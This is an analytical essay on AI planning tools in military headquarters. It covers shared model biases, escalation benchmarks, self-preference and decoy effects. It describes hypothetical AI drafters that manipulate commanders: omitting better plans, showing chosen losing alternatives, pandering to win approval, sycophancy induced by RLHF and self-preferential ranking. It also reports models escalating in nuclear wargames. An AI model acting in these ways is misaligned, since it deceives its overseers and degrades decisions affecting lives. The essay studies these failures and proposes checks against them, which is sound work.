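At a correlation of 0.2, the human staffs are collectively about as far off as the model. The model does worse only if the correlation is below about 0.15.

There seems to be no published figure for military staffs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro 2026) cites earlier research that puts the correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3. Officers share the same training, so their errors may be more correlated than that. The size of the model's bias matters just as much. A model with a bias of 5 points would do worse than the human staffs at every correlation in the table.

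### Which preferences have researchers measured?

A model can only spread a bias if its preferences stay much the same from one decision to the next. Economists have tested this with money. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between pairs of investment portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures its risk. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Buchanan and Foster then fitted a formula to the answers:

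value = *μ* − *β*(*μ*² + *σ*²)

Here *μ* is the expected return, *σ* is the standard deviation and *β* is the model's aversion to risk. Every model was risk averse, but *β* ranged from 0.0031 to 0.0114. By this formula, if a portfolio's standard deviation rose from 30% to 35%, its return would have to rise from 10% to 11.1% to compensate for the added risk under the least risk-averse model, and to 15.2% under the most risk-averse. If these differences carried over to military risk, which the study did not test, changing the model could change which attacks looked worthwhile.

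The models always preferred a portfolio with a higher return and less risk, and they seldom contradicted themselves across three portfolios. But rewording the question changed some of the results. Ministral 3, the most cautious model, dropped from 0.0114 to about 0.0043 under two other wordings. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, dropped from 0.0091 to almost zero when the same facts appeared in a compact layout. Google's Gemma 4 hardly changed. Adding a clearly inferior third portfolio also changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two, so a throwaway option might influence both the commander and the model that compares the plans.

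A benchmark from CSIS and Scale AI, the company that leads Thunderforge, is closer to military decisions. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 66,473 questions, made by swapping different countries into 400 expert-written scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances.

The models differed significantly only on escalation. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B and the small Llama 3.1 8B recommended force much more readily than OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Qwen2 chose the escalatory option almost 45% of the time, according to CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*. Models from the same company also differed, with the small version of Llama choosing force at a rate 26% higher than the large version. A later edition, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues' *Critical Foreign Policy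 Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (2026), added the Chinese model DeepSeek V3, which was also among the more escalatory.

Other leanings were common to all the models. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports that all eight models in the later group recommended more escalation for the United States, Britain and France than for China and Russia. An American headquarters that switched to another company's model would probably have found the same leaning there. The results were much the same when Jensen and colleagues used only scenarios that applied to all five of their main countries, so the choice of scenarios probably doesn't explain the difference.

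The benchmark has no correct answers, and no officers or diplomats took it for comparison. It shows that models favor different choices, but not that their preferences are stronger than people's. Most of the models tested also date from 2024.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in crises that developed over many turns (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and chose from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the options for severity but didn't show the models the scores. A score of 450 marked the use of tactical nuclear weapons, 850 a threat of strategic nuclear strikes and 1,000 a full nuclear exchange.

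The models had distinct styles. Claude's highest move in a game had a median score of about 850, with or without a deadline. GPT-5.2's median was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. Gemini was erratic and the only model to deliberately choose all-out nuclear war.

In Payne's games, the models chose from a list that included eight options involving a concession, but none ever chose one, even when losing. The mildest move any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. A model that writes its own list might leave out moves it never chooses, and the commander would then see three options that all involve pressing on.

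Payne had no human players for comparison, and a contest for territory with a winner and a loser may discourage concessions. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, so he couldn't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. A large offensive puts many headquarters under deadlines at once. If time pressure does explain the change in GPT-5.2, a model they all share could make them all more aggressive on the same day.

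### Do different companies' models make the same mistakes?

An obvious remedy is to use several models, so that their biases cancel out. This works only if the biases differ.

Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. By the formula used for human staffs, *N* advisers whose errors have a correlation of *r* are worth 1/(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*) independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore worth about 1.2 independent models (Spiro puts it at 1.3), and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1 independent people.

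The 0.77 probably exaggerates how much bias the models share. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If an event is 70% likely and doesn't happen, every well-informed forecaster will be wrong by 70 points in the same direction, even without bias. The average errors are better evidence of shared bias. All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by between 7 and 14 percentage points. A commander who consulted all three about a possible enemy attack might take their agreement as confirmation, even though they all tend to overestimate.

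People may share the models' leanings. Across five subjects, including geopolitics and technology, the models tended to overestimate most where human forecasters had also overestimated most before ChatGPT appeared. Five subjects are too few to be conclusive, and the pattern disappeared in later questions. But if models learn their biases from what people write, officers who check an AI draft may miss its mistakes because they would have made the same ones. Spiro found no sign that the models had influenced the expert forecasters, although the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

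Models can also share specific wrong answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four got six of them wrong, and the models were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared. There were only 12 such answers, and the overlap was not statistically significant, so the result is more a reason to be cautious about relying on agreement than a measurement of the risk.

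A headquarters that wants a second model should look for one that fails on different problems. It can check this with the measure in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), which is how often two models give the same wrong answer, out of the questions that at least one of them got wrong. As the paper's title indicates, differences in how two models were produced help predict how often they fail together. The company's name alone is a poor guide, as the two versions of Llama show.

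It also matters who compares the models' answers. Suppose a model weighs advice from two systems that are wrong equally often, but one makes mistakes at random and the other tends to make the same mistakes as the model itself. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), the model will adopt more of the second system's errors because it already finds those answers plausible. A headquarters with several AI drafters would therefore do better to show the commander their competing plans than to have one of the models merge them into a single set.

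A defence ministry could also give different models to different headquarters. On escalation, where the models in the benchmark differed most, this would replace one shared bias with several that partly cancel out. But a brigade's readiness to attack would then depend partly on which company supplied its model.

### A model that ranks its own plans

When an AI drafts hundreds of plans, something has to narrow them down, and the easiest choice is the same model that wrote them. Its bias then affects both how the plans are written and which ones are selected.

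A larger pool makes this worse. When the model that overrates aggressive plans by 2 points compares one aggressive plan with one cautious plan, it prefers the aggressive one about 56 times in 100. If it instead scores 150 of each, a pool about as large as those in the DASH 2 trial, and gives the commander the plan with the highest score, that plan will be aggressive about 64 times in 100. The best plans in a large pool are close together, so a small bias decides between them more often. The commander still loses less than 2 points each time and probably gets a better plan than a small pool would have provided, but the choice between attacking and waiting depends more on the model.

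Models may also favour plans because they wrote them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six recent models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. In a headquarters, a model with this bias might rank its own plan above a better one from the operations officer, and the commander might never see the officer's plan.

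More capable models won't necessarily be fairer. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that greater capability did not reduce this self-preference and could make it worse. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) trained models to have different characters and had them judge the same stories. A judge's character affected its scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories from their own character or model family. Self-preference may therefore depend on the task, and none of these tests involved military plans.

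Even an impartial model may be a poor judge of plans that nobody has tried. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, for 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had a clear preference. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. As with courses of action, someone has to choose between research proposals before seeing any results.

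A headquarters can avoid some of these problems by hiding who wrote each plan and having officers do the ranking. With 300 plans, however, officers would still need software to draw up a shortlist. They could check the software by reading a random sample of the plans it rejected.

### Can prompts, new versions or testing remove the bias?

A model's advice depends partly on who is asking and how. In the donation study, the model gave everything to charity when asked directly but suggested giving much less in conversation. Officers who write their own prompts or build their own assistants will get different plans from the same model.

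Using different prompts doesn't necessarily remove a shared bias. If 100 headquarters use different prompts, and each prompt randomly shifts the model's 2-point bias up or down by about 5 points, the average bias is still about 2, give or take 0.5. The prompts change the average only if they push in a common direction, as they would if every commander told the model to avoid casualties. Developers can deliberately shift the average with a standard prompt, such as the one written for COA-GPT, but any mistake in that prompt also becomes a shared bias.

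Prompts can also bring back missing options. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to recommend products such as cordless drills and hiking jackets. The models had no catalogue, so they had to come up with the options themselves, as an AI planner does. They often left out well-known brands. Different brands appeared when the request described what the customer needed, and models could name some of the missing brands when given a distinctive clue. A commander can recover a missing river crossing in the same way, but has to think of the crossing first.

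A bias in one model may be absent from the version that replaces it, so over many years the biases of successive versions might partly cancel out. But a war may end before the next version arrives, and an update changes the advice in every headquarters at once, whereas human staffs replace their members a few at a time. Some leanings also survive an update. Payne saw striking parallels between the models in his crisis games and an earlier generation in a study of nearly 32,000 decisions in a simple game of cooperation and betrayal.

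The best argument for a common model is that one team can measure its bias and correct it for everyone. An army would have to retrain thousands of officers to correct a bias that human staffs share. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* recommends routine testing and auditing of models before governments use them. CSIS also tests new models as companies release them, according to its *Hawkish AI?*.

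An AI drafter is also much easier to test for omitted options than a human staff. Malthouse and colleagues listed the main competing brands from market data, added others that turned up in trial runs, and put the same request to each model repeatedly in separate sessions. They counted how often each brand appeared. Military researchers could do the same with a list of workable plans for a past battle. They can't ask a human staff to plan the same battle 100 times, because the officers would remember their earlier answers.

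Once developers have found a bias, they may be able to change it. Buchanan and Foster retrained Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen attitude to risk. They aimed for a *β* of 0.0001 in one version and 0.0045 in another, and measured 0.000087 and 0.00456 on portfolios the model had not seen in training. If a similar correction removed three-quarters of the 2-point bias in the invented example, 0.5 points would remain. That would equal the typical error in the average of 100 fully independent human staffs, and would be well below the 2.3 points for staffs whose errors have a correlation of 0.2.

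Portfolios are simpler than battles, though, and a correction may not hold in conditions that the testers left out. Anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in Payne's open-ended games would have thought it too passive, and might have made it more aggressive before testing it with a deadline. Someone could also use the same retraining method to give a model a preference deliberately.

Developers also need a target for how much risk the model should favor. In the portfolio experiment, the researchers chose a number, but armies have no agreed figure for how much risk a brigade should take, and the right amount changes with the mission. If a central office sets this target, it takes over part of each commander's role in approving the criteria for comparing plans.

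## Does cheap drafting produce more convincing false alternatives?

A model has to present alternatives to the plan it recommends. Human staffs sometimes include throwaway options, which a commander can often recognize because they are unfinished. An AI system can finish every plan, including those with no chance of being chosen, which may make throwaway options harder to recognize.

### What a thin plan tells the commander

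The throwaway options that human staffs write tend to lack detail because detail takes time. Brender imagines a staff wondering whether it has wasted "hours, days, or weeks" on two plans that the commander turned down. An army manual that Pitts cites suggests spending 20% of the available time on developing courses of action. A staff with ten hours would have two for all its plans, and a plan it doesn't expect to use will get very little of that time.

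A few practical questions can expose such a plan. Pitts describes the rehearsal of a night attack in which four companies were to follow the same route into a built-up area. When one company commander asked what order they would go in, the battalion's leaders realized they had never decided. They intended to carry out that plan, so a lack of detail gives the commander a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove that a plan is a throwaway.

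A language model can quickly write an order of march, a resupply schedule and a timeline for every plan, so a commander who asks about these details will get an answer. Some of the details may be wrong, as the brigade from the 101st Airborne found with travel times.

In an invented example, half of the alternatives a commander sees are throwaways. With a human staff, 70% of the throwaways and 20% of the serious alternatives are thin. A commander who treats thin alternatives as throwaways and detailed ones as serious will be right 75% of the time. If an AI system drafts every alternative in detail, the same rule will be right only half the time.

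On the other hand, faster drafting should eliminate some throwaways. Chersicla attributes them partly to a shortage of time and a belief that alternatives aren't worth the effort, and both reasons are weaker when a full plan takes a minute to draft. Throwaways might therefore become rarer, but a larger share of those that remain would be meant to steer the commander, and they would be harder to spot.

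### Choosing the losers from a large pool

A drafter with hundreds of candidate plans can pick alternatives that would work but are certain to lose the comparison, so it doesn't have to invent a bad plan or lie about a good one.

In the earlier example, the drafter wanted the commander to choose a plan worth 70 points when the best available was worth 80. Suppose it now has 300 candidates, about as many as some tools produced for each weapon-matching problem in the DASH 2 trial. It leaves out every plan worth more than 70 points and shows the commander three, worth 70, 67 and 66. Every figure in the briefing is correct, and so is the statement that the recommended plan is the best of the three. The commander still loses 10 points, even without deferring to the recommendation.

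A staff with only six plans would have had to present the plan that scored 70 alongside plans that scored 60 and 50. The larger pool lets the drafter choose alternatives that score closer to 70, which makes the options look more like the result of a thorough search.

A large pool also makes it easier to find a plan that is worse than the recommended one on every criterion. Suppose staff officers compare plans on six independent criteria, and the recommended plan is average on all of them. A random candidate has a 1 in 64 chance of being worse on all six, so a pool of 300 would contain about five such plans. A staff with three other plans would have only about a 5% chance of finding even one, and would otherwise have to construct it deliberately.

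Software can produce false alternatives even if nobody intends it to. If developers tell it to present one clear recommendation and two workable alternatives that differ from it, the software may choose alternatives that are clearly worse. An investigator would find no false statement and no instruction to mislead.

### How an inferior plan can help the one beside it

Suppose plan P gains 8 points and loses 6, while plan Q gains 5 and loses 3. P gains more but also loses more, so the choice depends on how much the commander minds losses. The drafter now adds plan R, which gains 7 and loses 7. R is worse than P on both counts, but worse than Q only on losses. Nobody should choose R, yet adding a plan like it can draw people from Q to P. Psychologists call this the attraction effect, and they call R the decoy.

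Part of the effect can come from the scoring table, before the commander has even looked at it. In the decision matrices shown by Schropfer (2016), a US Army captain, the staff ranks the plans on each criterion, multiplies each rank by a weight and adds up the results. The lowest total wins. If losses count one and a half times as much as gains, the three plans score as follows:

| Plan | Gain | Loss | Score with only P and Q | Score with R added |
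|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 6 | 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4 | 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4 |
| Q | 5 | 3 | 2 + 1.5 × 1 = 3.5 | 3 + 1.5 × 1 = 4.5 |
| R | 7 | 7 | – | 2 + 1.5 × 3 = 6.5 |

Adding plan R to plans P and Q changes the winner from Q to P. R ranks between them on gains, so Q drops from second to third on that measure, although neither P nor Q has changed.

A staff can prevent this by scoring the actual quantities rather than their ranks. Subtracting 1.5 times the loss from the gain gives P a score of −1 and Q a score of 0.5, whether or not R is included. Brender's method allows either approach. In his example, a planner can rank artillery fire above deception for silencing enemy air defences, or can show that artillery would silence them for 60 minutes and deception for 30.

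### Experiments on the attraction effect

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose between products such as beers, cars and television sets, each described by two numbers. One beer cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, while another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. A third beer, at $1.80 with a rating of 40, was meant to make students more likely to choose the first.

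On average, a decoy raised the share of the product it was meant to help by about 9 percentage points, although only about 2% of choices went to the decoy. Decoys that were worse on both counts, like plan R, added 8 points, while decoys that matched the favoured product's stronger feature but were worse on its weaker one added 13. When some of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the difference was only 3 points, perhaps because many repeated their earlier answers.

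The decoy effect can grow when people expect to explain their choices. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, told some of 372 students that their classmates would see their choices and might ask for reasons, and promised the others confidentiality. Simonson compared each product's share when it was clearly better than the decoy with its share when its rival was. The gap averaged about 24 percentage points for students promised confidentiality and 41 for those who might have to give reasons. Because the comparison is between decoys that favor opposite products, a single decoy would probably have about half that effect.

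Simonson argues that a decoy makes a choice easier to justify. Anyone can see that P is better than the decoy, R, which gives people a reason to choose P even though whether it is better than Q is a matter of judgement. Commanders might find such a reason useful because they have to justify their decisions to superiors, and sometimes to an inquiry. But Simonson expected the effect to be strongest when people don't know what those judging their decision want, so it may be weaker for commanders, who usually have a fair idea of what headquarters wants.

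### Does it work outside a table of numbers?

*The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports 38 studies of the attraction effect and concludes that it may have little practical importance. The effect appeared in four of the five cases in which numbers alone described the options. It was not significant in any of the 27 studies in which people could see, taste or otherwise judge at least one feature without a number.

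Some of their studies changed only how they presented the information. In one, people chose between a safe bet and a risky one. Adding a decoy raised the share choosing the risky bet from 14% to 28% when the chances of winning appeared as percentages. When the chances appeared as shaded areas on a wheel, the share rose only from 24% to 26%.

A decoy can even make the option it resembles less attractive. When Frederick and colleagues added an unappealing brand of spring water to a choice between two bottled waters, the share choosing the ordinary spring water fell from 70% to 52%. A reckless version of a bold attack might put a commander off bold attacks altogether.

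Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found more support for the effect in a larger, more recent experiment, *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*. They tested 2,293 people with six kinds of product and 24 ways of presenting them, and found a significant effect in 23 of the 24. When people didn't pick the decoy, they chose the favoured product about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if there were no effect. The figure was 62% with tables of numbers and 58% with bar charts.

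The two sets of results are easier to reconcile than they seem. People can compare exact amounts in a bar chart, but not in a photograph of a hotel room. Hasan and colleagues also found a weaker effect for the three products with new figures than for the two whose figures came from an earlier experiment that had shown a strong effect.

A decision briefing falls in between, because the commander sees sketches on a map as well as a table of scores. Frederick and colleagues had five cases in which people saw a picture or a description along with all the numbers, and the decoy effect appeared in two. Staffs that follow Brender's advice to use only risks they can measure would bring the briefing closer to the conditions in which decoys work. Using many criteria would probably weaken the effect, as Huber and colleagues expected, because people would find it harder to notice that one plan is worse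 than another on every criterion.

The order of the plans matters too. In Hasan and colleagues' experiment, people chose the favoured product 66% of the time when it came in the middle, straight after the decoy, but only 56% or 57% of the time when its rival separated it from the decoy. An AI system that lays out the slides also controls the order of the plans, and a staff could remove the advantage by shuffling them.

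Like the research on middle options, these experiments mostly involved consumer goods. They make it plausible that a decoy could tip a close decision between two plans, but they don't show that a decoy would persuade a commander to accept a much worse plan.

### Does polish make a weak plan more credible?

The evidence on this is thin. The most direct account comes from Christopher Denzel, a Marine Corps planner at the headquarters of US Forces Japan, where planners used language models in their daily work. Denzel's 2026 War on the Rocks article, *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, warned that AI makes "balanced, defensible plans cheap and plentiful". Denzel had seen staffs treat a coherent AI recommendation as an acceptable substitute for a decision. Denzel thinks the most dangerous failures will look orderly, with disciplined language and reasonable assumptions,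 even though nobody has decided which objective matters most.

This is one officer's observation, without a comparison group. The donation experiment doesn't settle the question either, because the AI wrote more and also gave more reasons, so the effect of length can't be separated from the effect of the arguments.

Polish doesn't favour the recommended plan if it makes every plan look equally better. A human staff that finishes its favourite plan and only sketches the rest gives the favourite an advantage. An AI system could remove that advantage by developing all the plans equally. Commanders would then give fairer consideration to a serious alternative that officers had no time to work out.

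The greater danger may be that a commander who sees three finished plans assumes the search for options is finished too, and doesn't ask for a fourth. Researchers could test this by giving officers the same weak alternatives, either as one-page sketches or as full orders, and counting how many in each group ask for another plan.

### More plans for the commander too

Fast drafting also helps the commander who has to choose. A human staff can reasonably object that drafting another course of action would take all night. With AI, the commander can ask for a plan that uses half the fuel or avoids the main road and have a draft before the briefing ends.

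Denzel recommends using this speed to compare several ways of understanding the problem. US Forces Japan has military, diplomatic and policy responsibilities, for which it answers to different authorities. The planners had models, mostly Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, produce several accounts of the command's purpose. Each account was coherent, but it explained one role by treating another as secondary. After seeing where each account failed, the planners advised the commander to keep three separate roles instead of combining them.

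Denzel wants staffs to show commanders both what each framing proposes and where it fails. A false alternative would then be less useful to the drafter, because the staff would also have to explain what the recommended plan sacrifices. Comparing the failures can also reveal that three apparently different plans rest on the same idea. At US Forces Japan, though, the planners themselves worked out why each framing failed. If the model also writes the criticism, it can be too mild about the plan the model favours.

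A commander can also ask for the best case for each rejected plan. Reading it could undo some of the drafter's influence, as with the cadets who had a robot or human adviser. But a model could write an equally good case for a decoy. The commander would learn more if an officer or another model wrote the case, with the same facts and the freedom to change the plan.

None of this gives the commander more time to read the plans. Denzel argues that headquarters now lack "the willingness to say no" more than anything else.

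### Which tests expose a false alternative?

Some traditional checks work well on a hasty human throwaway but poorly on a finished plan that the drafter has selected to lose.

| Question | What it exposes | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Does the plan pass the five screening tests? | A plan that can't work or is a near copy | A workable, distinct plan that is sure to lose |
| What is the order of march, and when do the mortars get more ammunition? | An unfinished sketch | An inferior plan with every detail filled in |
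| Would the staff be willing to carry it out? | A plan included for show | A plan that is merely second best |
| Could it serve as a branch or deception plan? | A plan that could never have worked | Most workable but inferior plans |
| Is it worse than another plan on every count? | A decoy such as R | A plan that loses less obviously |
| What priorities would make it the best plan? | A plan that can't win under any priorities | A plan that wins only under extreme ones |

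The willingness test comes from Chersicla's rule that planners shouldn't present a course of action they aren't willing to execute. A second test comes from Brender's argument that rejected plans should be usable as branch or deception plans. An AI-drafted alternative may pass both tests even if it was included only to be rejected.

The test about priorities is the hardest of these to pass. Let *w* be the number of points of gain the commander would give up to avoid one point of loss. A plan is then worth its gain minus *w* times its loss. P beats Q if *w* is below 1, and Q beats P if *w* is above 1, so each is a real option for some commander. R does not beat P at any value of *w*.

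Suppose plan S gains 6 and loses 5. Neither P nor Q is better than S on both counts, so the simpler check doesn't flag it as a decoy. But S beats P only if *w* is above 2 and beats Q only if *w* is below 0.5, so no commander who values plans this way would choose it from the three.

A plan that gains 9 and loses 20 wins only if *w* is below 1/14, meaning the commander would accept more than 14 points of loss for one extra point of gain. A drafter could truthfully say that some commander might prefer this plan, so the commander should ask which priorities would favor it, not just whether such priorities exist. The answer also depends on honest estimates of gain and loss, and those two numbers can't capture everything that matters in a battle.

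These questions apply only to plans the commander can see. P will still pass them all if the drafter has left out a plan that gains 8, as P does, but loses only 4. But software can keep all its candidate plans and their scores, which a human staff rarely has time to do. The commander could have someone other than the drafter search the discarded plans for any that gain at least as much as the recommended one and lose less. That search would find the missing plan, provided the model generated it and scored it fairly. To find plans the model never produced, the commander would need officers or a different model to draft some before seeing the first model's options.

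## Does an adviser without a career give straighter advice?

Staff officers who slant a briefing often have their own careers in mind. An AI drafter has no career, so it has no personal stake in whether a general likes its advice. This doesn't guarantee honest advice, because careers also give officers reasons to be careful and truthful, and an AI drafter lacks those reasons too.

### How careers distort and discipline advice

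Officers depend on their superiors for promotion. Rapp writes that a lieutenant who questions the captain's plans, or a major who constantly questions the colonel's ideas, is unlikely to get a good evaluation. Most generals have spent 25 years rising through a system like this, although Rapp makes an exception for the best units and denies that the military has produced a cohort of yes-men. Officers may also favour plans that give their own service a leading role or that will be easiest to defend at an inquiry.

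Reports can be slanted for reasons other than ambition. In Vietnam, Generals William Westmoreland and Paul Harkins kept sending President Johnson optimistic reports, and Rapp doesn't think they were deliberately lying. The generals also had to consider how their own troops and allies would react to a gloomy assessment. An AI drafter has no troops to encourage, although it might pick up the same optimism from officers' reports.

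Careers can also keep officers honest. A logistics officer whose fuel estimate strands a brigade may lose the job, and colleagues will remember the mistake. Planners who deploy with the unit also have a strong reason to check their work, because they share the danger if the plan is wrong.

Economists have modelled several ways an adviser's interests can spoil the advice. An AI drafter meets some of the assumptions behind these models but not others.

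### Agreeing with the boss

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argued that employees conform to their supervisors' opinions because firms need to make them work hard and can judge the results only subjectively. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* sets out the basic model. A boss wants to know some number *X*. The employee produces an estimate, *S*, which is more accurate the harder the employee works. The boss also has a rougher estimate, *B*. If nobody will ever learn *X*, the boss can only reward the employee for how close *S* comes to *B*. This encourages hard work, because a good estimate of *X* will usually be near *B*, but it also encourages the employee to find out what the boss thinks.

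Suppose a staff officer estimates that capturing a town will take five days, and the commander thinks three. If the two estimates are equally reliable, the best guess is four. An officer who has heard the commander's figure, and whose evaluation depends on matching it, will report three. The commander then feels more confident in the three-day estimate, even though the officer's report added no information.

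Prendergast concluded that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. This is a good argument for an AI drafter, which needs no incentive pay to work hard. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. However, a promotion board has much cruder tools than an economist designing a contract.

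Overcoming Bias objects that if the model were right, bosses would hide their opinions until the last moment, but the bosses of real yes-men usually make theirs clear. One explanation it offers is that bosses have bosses too, who may think less of a manager whose subordinates disagree. Commanders have a better reason to speak early, since their guidance limits what the staff can leave out, but a yes-man can also use that guidance to work out what the commander wants to hear.

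Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval (2012), in *Ingratiation and Favoritism*, tested this kind of behaviour in a laboratory. Three workers did a task, and a manager decided which one got the highest payment. In one version, the workers could change their stated opinions on art and public policy after learning the manager's. A majority did so, and a comparison with workers whose payments were random showed that their reasons were mostly strategic. Workers who did worse at the task tended to conform more. Many managers rewarded agreement, though most rewarded performance.

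Workers were less likely to change their opinions when they had to pay to do so. Tying managers' pay to the workers' output made managers care more about performance, but the workers flattered them as much as before. The opinions had nothing to do with the task, so the experiment shows that bosses like agreement but not that this preference leads to worse plans.

The wish to look clever can also lead people to disagree. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, argue that some people defy instructions so that others will think they have better information. A commander with an ambitious staff may therefore face needless objections as well as needless agreement.

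### Agreeing with colleagues

According to *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990), managers who want others to think they are good at their jobs may copy each other's decisions and ignore important things they privately know.

In a military version of the model, an attack will either succeed or fail, and two officers give their advice in turn. Let *α* be the probability of success before either has spoken, and *P* the probability that an officer's private judgement is right. Able officers are right more often than mediocre ones, but nobody knows which are able. Superiors think better of an officer whose advice proves right, so each officer backs whichever outcome looks more likely.

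Suppose *α* is 0.55 and *P* is 0.65. The first officer privately judges that the attack will succeed and says so, which raises the estimated probability of success to 69%. The second privately judges that it will fail. The two judgements cancel out, so the estimate returns to 55%. Success is still more likely than not, so the second officer supports the attack to protect their own reputation.

If success gains 10 points and failure loses 20, attacking gains the commander an average of 0.8 points at a 69% chance of success but loses an average of 3.5 at 55%. The second officer knew enough to stop the attack but had a career reason to keep quiet, because superiors judge the officers by whether they were right and not by how much harm their mistakes do.

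Scharfstein and Stein believed that herding required a further condition, that able managers tend to make the same mistakes, so a disagreement makes both look less able. In a comment on the paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that herding doesn't require this condition except in a special case, which in the military version is when *α* is exactly one half.

In the model, a career can also improve advice. The first officer gives honest advice because being right improves an officer's reputation. An officer with no reputation at stake and no other interest in the result would have no reason to be honest or dishonest, or even to study the problem.

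### Recommending what the commander will approve

An adviser without a career can still give distorted advice. In *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013), the adviser agrees with the decision-maker about which projects are better, but gets nothing if the decision-maker rejects them all.

Suppose a commander can choose a risky plan, choose a steady plan, or wait. The risky plan is worth either 1 or 7 points, and the steady plan either 4 or 6, with each value equally likely. Only the drafter knows the actual values. Waiting is worth 5.2 points to the commander and nothing to the drafter.

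If the drafter always recommended the better plan, it would recommend the risky plan only when that plan was worth 7, so the commander would trust the recommendation. But a recommended steady plan could be worth 4 or 6, which averages 5, so the commander would wait instead. The drafter therefore has a reason to recommend the risky plan even when it is worse.

In Che and colleagues' equilibrium, the commander always accepts a recommendation for the risky plan but accepts one for the steady plan only a quarter of the time. When the risky plan is worth 1 and the steady plan 4, the drafter recommends the risky one with probability (2*b* − 10) / (*b* − 4), where *b* is the value of waiting. If *b* is 5.2, that probability is one in three. Passing over the steady plan when it is weak makes the drafter more believable when it does recommend that plan.

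The commander averages 5.75 points, but would average 6 if waiting were worth only 5. So a better fallback can leave the commander worse off, because the drafter has to try harder to persuade.

### Which of these problems does an AI drafter have?

| Model | What the adviser must want | Could this apply to an AI drafter? |
|---|---|---|
| Prendergast | To match the superior's opinion | Yes, if people rate its answers and prefer agreement |
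| Scharfstein and Stein | To look able beside colleagues | Only indirectly, through the company that sells it |
| Che and colleagues | To get a plan approved instead of none | Yes, if developers reward it for approved plans |

Developers could create the problem in the last row without noticing. If they score a planning tool by how often commanders accept its plans, advice to wait counts as a failure. They can reduce it by treating waiting as an option and giving the tool full credit when waiting is the right advice.

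Sycophancy, or matching the boss's opinion, is the best-studied of the three problems in AI systems. A training process that favours agreement is enough to produce it, even if the system has no ambition.

### How training can produce a yes-man

Companies usually train chat models partly on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and a second system, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developers then adjust the chat model to produce answers that score highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found in preference data from Anthropic that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

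In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) calculated how this training changes how often a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief. In a simplified version of their result, training multiplies the odds of agreement, *p* / (1 − *p*), by *e*^(*βg*), where *p* is how often the model agrees before training, *g* is how much higher the reward model scores agreement than correction, and *β* is how hard the training pushes towards high scores.

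When *βg* is 1, a model that starts by agreeing 30% of the time ends up agreeing 54% of the time, while one that starts at 1% ends up at only about 3%. A commander's opinion will therefore hardly sway a planning model that is almost certain a bridge can't carry tanks. It can have much more influence when the model might have answered either way, such as on whether a flank is safe enough.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, and for each they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Agreement got the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer from more attempts made the model more sycophantic on those questions and more truthful on the rest. A headquarters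 that has software draft hundreds of plans and pick the one with the highest predicted approval could get either result.

Shapira and colleagues suspect the problem is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because people like answers that match their own mistakes. They have not tested this. If they are right, a headquarters should be wary of retraining its planning tool on ratings from the commanders who requested the plans.

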